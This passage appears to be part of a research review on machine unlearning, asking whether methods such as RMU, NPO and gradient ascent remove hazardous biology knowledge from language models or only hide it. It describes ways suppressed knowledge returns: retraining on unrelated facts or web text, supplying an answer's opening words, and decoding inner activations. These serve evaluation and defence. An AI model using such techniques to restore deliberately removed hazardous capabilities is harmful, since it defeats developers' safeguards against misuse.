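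Researchers can also separate knowledge after a model's original training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. They copied the experts that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text, and added the copies to the model as new experts. They then trained the model further, letting hazardous text change only the new experts and general text only the original ones. During this training, the router learned to send hazardous text to the new experts.

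Removing the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than three points. This model is much larger and newer than the Wikipedia models, and its hazardous knowledge was originally spread across its ordinary weights. Training moved only part of that knowledge into the new experts. The rest stayed in the original experts and in parts of the network frozen during training, so Jin and colleagues used a light round of RMU to deal with it.

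## Testing for hidden knowledge by retraining on other facts

Jin and colleagues used RMU for the hazardous knowledge they could not move, so it is unclear whether they removed that knowledge or only suppressed it. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised the clearest test of this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained unlearned models on some of the missing facts and checked whether other missing facts came back. When the facts came from a model's original training, accuracy on the other facts returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, whichever unlearning method they had used.

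If most unlearning only hides knowledge, its side effects may reflect how far the hiding extends more than what the model stores together.

### What counts as removing a fact

Suppose a developer trains a model, then makes it unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Deeb and Roger imagine a second world in which the correct year is 1949 and the developer follows the same procedure. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should differ between the two worlds only because of randomness in training.

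Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal then requires

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about one quantity that disappears when someone learns the other. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, a model that knows the date carries one bit of information about it. After complete removal, someone who could read every weight would still have to toss a coin. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method could change that.

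This standard is hard to meet, because a model that gives the true answer an unusually low probability still carries information about it, even if it never produces that answer. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, made them unlearn some of the cities, and compared them with models that had never learned those cities. In GPT-2 Small, the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct city averaged about −9 in the never-taught model, but −33 and −36 in two models unlearned with NPO. Part of the drop was general damage, since it also appeared for people the models had never learned about, but in every unlearned model the drop was larger for the people whose cities it had unlearned.

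### Splitting the missing facts in two

Measuring the remaining information directly would require rerunning history with a different founding date, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They randomly split the facts to be removed into two parts, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both parts, retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

The facts have to be independent, so that knowing $T$ doesn't help in guessing $V$. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help in guessing the year *Pac-Man* came out. If retraining on the first fact improves the model's answer about the second, the second must still have been in the weights. This probably happens because unlearning suppressed both facts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one also undoes it for the other.

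Other relearning tests retrain a model on the forgotten material itself and measure how quickly the model recovers it. A fast recovery could mean that the model is learning the material from scratch. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to many evaluations of unlearning. Retraining on facts that are independent of the forgotten ones largely avoids the problem.

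Deeb and Roger summarize each test as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might help any model. Suppose the original then scores 80% on $V$ and the unlearned model scores 72%. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%.

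The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. With four options, a model that had lost every fact would still score about 25%, a recovery rate of 31% in this example. A rate near 30% can therefore mean that the model recovered nothing. Subtracting the 25% chance score from both accuracies lowers the example's recovery rate from 90% to 47/55, or 85%.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Why one part doesn't reveal the other |
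|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | The events are separate |
| MMLU | Answers in academic and professional subjects | The two parts cover different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | A filter removed overlapping and skill-based questions |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | A random generator chose the years |

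The main model, Llama 3 8B, already knew many of the facts in the first three datasets from pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays through fine-tuning, a much shorter round of extra training. They applied unlearning to facts written as plain sentences, but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because forgetting a fact should not depend on its format.

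### Which facts came back

Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, limiting the loss of accuracy on retained questions to 5%. On all three pretrained datasets, retraining on $T$ brought accuracy on $V$ close to its original level. Each accuracy figure comes from two runs with 157 test questions each, so it is uncertain by up to about five percentage points, far too little to change the conclusion.

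Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they also had to protect other knowledge. They weakened the protection in RMU until accuracy on the retained questions for the Years dataset fell to 25%, but the forgotten dates still came back after retraining. So the model had lost the abilities it was meant to keep, as far as the test could measure, and still had the dates in its weights.

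They also retrained the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP. But Li and colleagues' linear probes had found almost no trace of the answers after RMU.

On the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but gradient difference and wrong-answer training both had rates below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% would mean a score of about 35%, only slightly above the control's. By this test, those two methods may really have removed most of the information.

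(An early draft reported that the birthdays came back too. That version of the dataset gave some names more than one birthday, and the result changed when Deeb and Roger fixed the error.)

They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse. Results from one dataset can't establish this, but they are a reason for caution about the many experiments that test unlearning on invented authors and other facts added by fine-tuning. A method that removes those facts may only hide facts the model learned in pretraining.

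### Checking the test on knowledge known to be there

A low recovery rate is informative only if the test can detect hidden facts. Deeb and Roger therefore built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays with the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then fixed the first half, where the birthdays had to be stored, and used gradient difference to train the second half to suppress some of them.

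The researchers made the hiding as selective as possible by training the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so that it could not simply stop answering questions about birthdays. After many attempts, accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the ones to keep. Retraining on these half-hidden facts was easy to assess because the right answer was known in advance. Accuracy on the held-out forgotten birthdays rose back to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model was meant to keep.

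Kaleem's experiment used the same idea with better controls. Some models had the facts locked in their fixed lower layers, and others had never learned them. Both kinds rarely gave the right city, at about the same rate, but after retraining on half of the forgotten people, the first kind improved more on the other half. Kaleem measured how well each test distinguished the two kinds, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Direct questions scored 0.52 to 0.55, and the gain from retraining scored 0.65 to 0.80.

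Models unlearned with ordinary NPO (0.58 to 0.69) and with RMU (0.82) also gained more than a never-taught model. The lower NPO figures are weak evidence, because Kaleem retrained only one never-taught model and so could not tell how much such models vary. Linear probes, by contrast, put the same models at about the never-taught level.

### Why a failed recovery doesn't prove removal

Deeb and Roger warn that their test can miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in its own way, perhaps in a different layer, retraining on $T$ would undo the hiding only for $T$.

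Research on memory offers a simple mathematical example. People who learned a scrambled keyboard layout, partly forgot it and then relearned some of the letters also improved on the others. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, call this free-lunch learning. Earlier work had proved that it also happens in simple linear networks when forgetting comes from random noise in the weights. Stone and Jupp proved that the effect reverses, on average, when every weight shrinks toward zero by the same factor:

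$$w_{\text{after}} = r\,w_{\text{before}}, \qquad 0<r<1$$

Relearning half of the associations then increases the error on the other half. In networks like the simulated ones, with 100 inputs and 100 associations, the theory implies that this error roughly doubles.

Yet shrinking the weights has removed no information. If $r$ is one half, doubling every weight restores all the associations perfectly. Retraining on other facts would wrongly suggest that the associations had been removed, because it doesn't undo this kind of forgetting. The example is far simpler than a language model, but it shows that a recovery test can fail even when all the information is still present.

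A commenter on a post by Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, raised the opposite worry: perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole of just the right shape, so that learning a few facts about the books would let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that someone might be able to extract the information from the hole. The definition of removal supports his reply, because a hole whose shape depends on which answers were correct carries information about them. If the shape were the same whatever the answers, it could not help a model recover an unguessable date.

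The test also can't measure the removal of skills. To test whether a model has lost the ability to program, researchers would need to split programming into two independent parts, but a model trained on one part would also learn some of the other. Roger suggests targeting the facts that a skill requires, such as Python syntax. That might work for programming, but which facts to remove when testing for a loss of general reasoning is less clear.

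### Training on ordinary web text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that the retraining material does not have to resemble the forgotten facts. They used RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to remove either the WMDP material or biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set for biology. They then trained the models on general web text. The table shows accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after training on the web text.

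| Model and method | Biology as a whole | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6 → 7.4 → 64.7 | 66.3 → 18.5 → 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6 → 9.7 → 59.9 | 66.3 → 14.6 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 69.6 → 11.7 → 71.3 | 71.0 → 3.0 → 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.6 → 13.6 → 69.5 | 71.0 → 10.8 → 72.0 |

A short round of training on general web text is unlikely to have taught the models nearly everything they had lost, although such text presumably contains some biology, and Doshi and Stickland did not have a model that had never been taught the material for comparison. They conclude that unlearning teaches a model a filter that stops it from answering.

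The scores after unlearning also suggest that the models kept some hidden knowledge. All the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models often gave no usable answer. After LLMU, Zephyr-7B answered only about 27% of the WMDP biology questions, but it got 69% of those right, compared with 67% before unlearning. The questions it answered may have been easier than the rest, but a model that had lost its knowledge of biology should have done much worse on them. After RMU, it got only 39% of the questions it answered right, so RMU also disrupted many of the answers that the model did give.

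Doshi and Stickland stress that rewording the questions raised some scores more than tenfold. But the largest increase, 1,750%, only took Llama's cybersecurity score from about 1% to 17.8%, which is still below chance. The recovery after training on web text is much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge.

Unlearning also caused large losses in general ability, especially with LLMU. When Doshi and Stickland used it to remove WMDP biology from Llama, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2%, and the MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 8.07 to 5.17. When they used it to remove all biology from Zephyr-7B, perplexity on web text rose from 7.9 to about two billion. That model could no longer predict ordinary English, but its biology score returned to 64.7% after the extra training, which shows that knowledge can remain in the weights even when general ability collapses.

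### How unrelated training can reverse forgetting

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this recovery in small two-layer networks. Each network learned a set of logical rules, such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and the researchers could see each rule as a pattern in the weights.

Researchers erased one rule from a network and then trained it only on the others. When they had used gradient ascent to erase the rule, it came back in 46% of the runs. When they had instead subtracted the weight changes that extra training on the rule would produce, it came back in 83%. The erased rule returned even though the rules shared no inputs.

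Kodama and colleagues compared the direction the weights moved during erasure with the direction they moved during retraining. Across their tests, 91 to 100% of the retraining movement lay along the same line as the erasure movement. For a rule with four inputs, a random movement would average about 42%. Retraining therefore tended to restore the weights' former arrangement, and the erased rule with it, rather than recovering the rule by chance.

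A third method left much less to recover. The researchers trained a new network to imitate the old one on every rule except the target. The new network's weights were arranged differently, and training it on the other rules never restored the erased rule. It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because their knowledge is much harder to divide into rules.

### Similar wording matters more than a similar topic

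*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found flaws in the evidence for researchers' assumption that forgotten knowledge returns most easily when the retraining text is about the same topic. In some comparisons in an earlier benchmark, the texts closest to the forgotten topic had also provided more training steps. With the same number of steps, the advantage of related texts mostly disappeared. Even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as text on the right topic.

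The researchers then separated the effects of topic and wording. They made a model forget ten invented authors and tested it by asking for their full names. One retraining set contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. Retraining on the second set brought back far more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, while the second restored them quickly. In a model that had never learned the ten authors, retraining on either set produced no correct names, so the sets themselves did not contain the answers.

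The result held outside invented biographies. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, retraining it on questions of the same form about characters such as Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored its Harry Potter answers. Retraining it on a passage about Harry Potter barely helped, even though the passage contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. The test was small, but matching the wording of the questions worked better than matching their topic in a comparison that favored topic.

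To check whether unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, the researchers supplied the opening words, such as "The full name of the author is". The model completed them with the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning prevented this. It also reduced the side effects on retained authors, raising their combined score from 0.16 to 0.31.

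This may help explain why Deeb and Roger's method works across unrelated subjects. In their MMLU test, $T$ and $V$ share no subject matter, but both consist of multiple-choice questions. It may also help explain the birthday result. Deeb and Roger wrote each birthday in several ways for unlearning, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965" and "In 1965, Aidan Li was born", which resembles the rewording that made forgetting last. But they also reworded the pretrained facts, and those came back, so varied wording can't be the whole explanation.

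### A suppressed ability is not a lesioned one

According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, patients who still have stored knowledge but can't reliably get at it may fail on an item in one task and succeed in another, and cues help them a great deal. Most of the unlearned models show similar signs. They fail a question in one form but answer it in another, and giving them the first words of an answer can bring back the rest.

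An ability that survives this kind of unlearning may still use the hidden knowledge, so the result doesn't separate the two as a real lesion would. A lost ability is just as ambiguous. Performance on introductory virology may drop only because the method disrupts those inputs too, in which case the collateral damage shows how far the suppression extends. That is still informative about the model, since it shows which inputs the model treats alike at the layers that unlearning changed. But inputs can be alike in wording or style as well as in the knowledge they require.

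Sondej and Yang found that collateral damage was closely linked to whether forgetting could be reversed. They carried out 50 unlearning runs and retrained each model on other facts from the same category. Forgetting that occurred before the model's loss on retained text rose by 0.1% survived retraining, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error because the pattern held there, so the exact number is less important.

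One explanation is that retraining on almost any biology repairs the general representations that crude unlearning breaks, such as the concept of a virus, and this makes the hazardous facts accessible again. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested this by measuring how much of the weight change in Llama-3.1-8B fell in the 50 directions in which the model's activations vary most on hazardous text. These directions are linked to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks". They contained 33 to 41% of the analyzed weight changes from four common unlearning methods and 34% of those from retraining.

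RepSelect, their own method, damps the shared directions much as CIR does, and only 6% of its changes fell in those directions. On hazardous biology, Llama gave the correct answers a probability of 1.7% after unlearning and only 3.3% after retraining on other facts, while MMLU accuracy stayed within one or two points of the original. Across five datasets and three models, the reduction that survived retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method. By the logic of Stone and Jupp's example, these results still don't prove removal, but RepSelect is much closer to a selective lesion than the earlier methods. It also acts on knowledge from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger found hardest to remove.

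If collateral damage is mostly suppression, it should be as reversible as the intended forgetting. Researchers could test this by unlearning hazardous virology with RMU, retraining the model on text that contains no virology, and checking whether its introductory virology returns along with its WMDP score. If both returned, that would suggest the model had lost access to its introductory virology rather than the knowledge itself. If only the hazardous knowledge returned, RMU would have hidden that knowledge but destroyed the harmless knowledge.

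## Traces of unlearned knowledge inside the network

Retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, but only by changing the model. Measurements of a model's activations and weights might show, before any retraining, whether the knowledge is still there and how it is suppressed. So far, they suggest that unlearning often adds something that suppresses an answer and leaves in place whatever produced it. In one experiment, much longer training eventually destroyed what it had first suppressed. But some common measures of similarity between models are unreliable indicators of how much knowledge remains.

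### Three versions of one model

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared each original model with its unlearned version and with the same model after a short round of retraining. They ran the same texts through all three versions and measured how much the activations had changed. (Wybitul and colleagues' measures of entanglement compared two subjects within one model.)

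One of their measures is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It makes a table of how similar each pair of texts is in one model's activations, makes the same table for the other model, and checks how well the two agree. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the tables, after centering, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

A score of 1 means both models arrange the texts in the same way, and a score near 0 means the arrangements have almost nothing in common.

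Another measure, the mean PCA distance, shows how far the average activation moved. In each layer, Xu and colleagues found the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most and calculated how far the average had moved along them. They then averaged these distances over all layers. They also checked whether the direction of greatest variation had turned, and used Fisher information, an average of squared gradients, to estimate how much each weight affects the predictions.

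Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also loses what it was supposed to keep, and reversible if brief retraining restores the forgotten material. These two distinctions give four classes of forgetting, and the goal of unlearning is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

A single removal was usually reversible. Using gradient ascent to unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on them from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step). Retraining on the same material brought accuracy back above 75%. CKA stayed close to 1 throughout.

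Repeated removals did much more damage. The table shows results for Yi-6B, using gradient ascent for 100 removal requests in a row. Each accuracy column gives the score before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance after unlearning → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
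| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but only the last one stayed ruined after retraining. The PCA distance distinguished it from the other two before any retraining, which the accuracy scores could not clearly do.

There is, however, no general distance threshold for reversibility. Unlearning was reversible at a distance of 31.7 in Yi-6B, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from a distance of 33.9. Within the Llama model, the relationship between distance and recovery also depended on the method. Retraining restored forget-set accuracy to 77.2% after gradient ascent with a distance of 2.6, but only to 43.6% after NPO with a distance of 1.3. The measure therefore seems most useful for comparing runs of one method on one model.

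Unlearning labeled "irreversible" has not necessarily destroyed the knowledge, because recovery can also fail when the retraining itself does damage. This seems to have happened in one run at the highest learning rate, where retraining on the forget set lowered accuracy on that set from 77.0% to 61.6%.

A successful recovery is also ambiguous, because Xu and colleagues mostly retrained on the forget set itself, which could have taught the model the material again. In one case they retrained on unrelated text, and forget-set accuracy rose from 0% to 65.7%. But accuracy here appears to be the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, so a model that regained only its general English and programming ability would recover much of it.

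### Mathematics that came back

The mathematics scores are better evidence. After the 100 removals of abstracts and code at the middle learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on GSM8K, the test of school word problems, fell from 39.6% to zero. Retraining on the abstracts and code restored it to 39.9%. Those texts presumably contain few school word problems, so the model can hardly have relearned the skill from them. The removals had therefore suppressed the skill, at least at this learning rate. At the highest learning rate, accuracy on GSM8K stayed at zero after retraining.

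Xu and colleagues also made Qwen-2.5-7B forget a collection of math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows its accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning by gradient ascent, and after retraining on the forgotten problems.

| Removals | Learning rate | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 80.1 → 73.3 → 78.3 | 9.0 → 6.2 → 9.0 |
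| 1 | 0.000006 | 80.1 → 30.2 → 77.6 | 9.0 → 1.1 → 8.6 |
| 6 | 0.000005 | 80.1 → 0.0 → 77.8 | 9.0 → 0.0 → 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 80.1 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 9.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 80.1 → 0.0 → 1.1 | 9.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 |

At the same learning rate, the model recovered from six removals but not from a hundred. But Yi-6B recovered from a hundred removals of abstracts and code at that rate, so the number of removals alone doesn't determine whether a model recovers.

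The MATH scores are hard to trust. The starting score of 9% is very low for a model that solves four-fifths of the GSM8K problems, and six removals with NPO raised it to 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the learning rate. The test probably measures, in part, how the model writes its answers, since unlearning mathematics is unlikely to have made the model better at it.

Xu and colleagues came closest to the goal with a version of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. After 50 removals, Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy was 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is warranted because they did not retrain this model on any of the forgotten texts, and in their other experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The model also lost 14 points on the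 retain set, so the removal damaged some of what the model was meant to keep.

### Neurons that hold an answer down

Similar activations before and after unlearning suggest that the knowledge is still there, but not what stops the model from expressing it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in the activations. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer by multiplying its activation $h$ by the effect of a small change in $h$ on the probability $P$ of that answer:

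$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

A neuron's score is positive if it makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. If it only hid the fact, they could stay much the same while the negative contributions grew.

Yang and colleagues tested unlearning methods on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about celebrities. Under most of the methods, the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible for this growth spurious unlearning neurons. These neurons appeared mostly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so unlearning may have cut the link between a person's name and the facts about that person.

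Their own method, SSIUU, prevents such neurons from forming by adding a penalty to gradient difference whenever a negative contribution changes from one training step to the next. Unlearning then has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it. With this penalty, positive contributions fell in many parts of the network, whereas with plain gradient difference they fell only in the last layers.

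Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, much as Deeb and Roger do for their recovery rate. The Llama model answered 48% of the remaining questions correctly after plain gradient difference, compared with 15% after SSIUU. For a Qwen model, the figures were 28% and 5%. SSIUU also preserved slightly more knowledge about other people. Blocking the suppressing neurons made forgetting last longer, which is better evidence that these neurons matter than the contribution scores alone.

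The scores are imprecise because the forget set had only about 33 questions, and Yang and colleagues tested each model only on the ones it had got wrong after unlearning. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%, and scores below that are no evidence of recovery. Most of the Llama scores after retraining on ordinary instructions were below that level, though Yang and colleagues interpret them as the return of forgotten knowledge.

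In a second test, on invented authors, suppression seems to have remained even with SSIUU. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 18% after unlearning but rose to 32% after retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts. With gradient difference, the overlap rose from 19% to 45%.

Yang and colleagues also examined the inner layers with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to its intermediate activations. They tested whether each layer ranked the correct answer above a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, several later layers did so only about 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. To score that far below chance, those layers must still carry information about the correct answer. After unlearning with SSIUU, the layers scored close to 50%.

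### Suppression first, loss much later

Suppression and removal may be stages of one process. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 12.6-million-parameter transformer on an artificial grammar, so that they knew exactly what it had learned. Each sequence starts as one symbol. Every symbol expands into a pair of symbols, so four levels of expansion produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, a symbol at each level could expand into any of six pairs, which work like synonyms.

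Training then continued on sequences that used only three of the six pairs. Unlike the unlearning methods described so far, this step used no forget loss to suppress the deleted rules, which were just absent from the new training data.

The deleted rules' share of the network's output soon fell from a half to almost nothing, but the network could still interpret them. When Luo and colleagues replaced part of a sequence with a deleted synonym, the network's internal representation hardly changed, and it still predicted the next token well. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

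The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. If training keeps pushing the weights in one direction, they move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

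If the learning rate is ten times lower, a consistent push on the weights takes ten times as long to have the same effect, and random drift takes a hundred times as long. At the three learning rates tested, the time to suppress the rules scaled as expected for a consistent push, while the time to lose their representations scaled as expected for random drift. So training seems to have suppressed the rules through a consistent push, and then destroyed their representations by accident as random changes to the weights built up.

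Further tests supported this account. Removing the pressure on tokens that were already very unlikely did not slow the loss of representations, but pulling the weights back toward their original values did. A strong enough pull prevented the loss, and the network still avoided the deleted rules. Keeping a model close to its original weights is a natural way to limit collateral damage from unlearning, but it may also preserve the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove.

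Luo and colleagues also retrained the network on the full grammar and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. When retraining began after suppression but before the loss of representations, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them, especially the rules at the top level. When retraining began at the latest point tested, the network relearned only the top-level rules faster than the new network learned them, and it relearned the rules at the other levels more slowly.

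The exception was the bottom level, which the new network learned within very few steps. The suppressed network was always slower there because it first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning is therefore not a reliable sign that knowledge has gone. Relearning also began to slow while the representations were still intact. Luo and colleagues ran this comparison with only one random seed.

A small model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, also lost its French in two stages. It stopped writing French within the first 100 steps of English-only training, but retraining on both languages at that point restored its French almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. In larger models trained to avoid certain styles of code formatting, the two stages were distinct only in some cases.

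If the same thing happens in unlearning, most current methods probably stop in the first stage, which would explain why retraining so often reverses their effects. Reaching the second stage could badly damage other knowledge. Random drift isn't aimed at any subject, so it would probably erode whatever the continuing training doesn't refresh, including the neighboring knowledge that retain sets tend to miss.

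### Connected facts

Some facts may also be more likely than others to survive unlearning. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) measured how closely the people and things in a question were connected to others in the source texts, which were the Harry Potter books and articles on US senators. They used this measure, along with the unlearning method, model size, subject and style of question, to predict which answers would survive. On unseen questions, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

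A fact's connectedness had opposite effects under the two unlearning methods. After training on generic replacement answers, models recalled well-connected facts more often than other facts (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33), as they had before unlearning. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, models recalled well-connected facts less often (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly damages the weights that connected facts share. That would fit entanglement, but the researchers measured connections in the texts, not in the models.

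### What similarity can miss

CKA can remain high even when a model has lost an ability. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes an experiment that deleted some of the main directions from a network's activations. CKA remained high after accuracy had dropped by more than 15%.

CKA can also be low when nothing useful has changed. The same survey describes how moving the representation of a single example can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical sets of activations almost to zero without making the classes any harder to tell apart. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that pairs of networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. The low CKA in Xu and colleagues' ruined models is therefore good evidence of a large change, but only the failed retraining suggests a loss.

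A more direct approach is to try to read the missing answer from the activations. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show why a model's output can be uninformative. At its last step, a model multiplies its activations by a matrix $W$ to give every possible token a score. If some direction $v$ satisfies

$$Wv = \lambda\mathbf{1}$$

then moving the activations along $v$ adds the same amount $\lambda$ to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The activations could encode the answer along $v$ and the output would never reveal it.

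They then trained a small decoder on each layer's activations to output the forgotten answers, training on part of the forget set and testing on the rest. It recovered many answers from inner layers, even where simpler linear probes had indicated that the model forgot them. This may explain why the linear probes found so little after RMU. But a decoder trained on some answers can learn patterns that help it guess others, so the result is most convincing when the same decoder fails on a model that never learned the facts.

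A model can't necessarily use a trace that is readable in its activations. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* by copying activations from an unlearned model into the original, one layer at a time. If the original can still produce the answer, the copied activations must contain enough information for its later layers to use. As a baseline, they copied activations from a model that had never been trained on the fact. If the baseline activations at a layer lowered the log-probability of the answer by 4 and the unlearned model's activations lowered it by 1, the fact would count as one-quarter erased at that layer.

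One study tested 20 measures on 60 small models, half of which had been trained on a set of facts about invented authors. Patching distinguished the two halves with an AUC of 0.971, the logit lens with 0.927, and CKA with 0.648. The models learned these facts through fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to knowledge from pretraining. Patching can also miss knowledge that remains in a new form after unlearning, because the original model's later layers might not be able to decode it.

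## Comparing unlearned models with models that never saw the material

Lee, Kim and Jo's patching test required a model that had never learned the fact in question. Such a model is easy to make when the facts concern fictional authors, but for hazardous biology, researchers have to train a language model from scratch on text that leaves the subject out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. These models did little better than chance on the harder of two tests of that material and kept nearly all of their general ability. Some unlearned models get similar scores. But the filtered models could still use the answer when a passage in the prompt contained it, and adding an unlearning method called circuit breaking removed that ability.

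### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

Every model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many scientific papers and exam-style questions.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains two or more of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers in the WMDP biology forget set. In the second, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and can let them through.

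The "strong" filter used the keyword list alone. It removed 8.4% of about 410 million web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web pages in the same way but used the classifier to review the final mixture, and removed 5.0% of its documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to match the unfiltered model's token count. The training was otherwise the same.

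Filtering is an imprecise way to remove one kind of knowledge. On a set of labeled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). Even with the classifier's review, the weak filter discarded an article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news item on oil prices and a programmer's question about hiding source code. The filtered models must also have missed a good deal of ordinary virology and immunology, so "hazardous biology" only roughly describes what was left out of their training data.

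### Passing the test without the knowledge

Always picking the longest of the four options gives a score of 46% on WMDP biology. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. A model with no knowledge of the subject can therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

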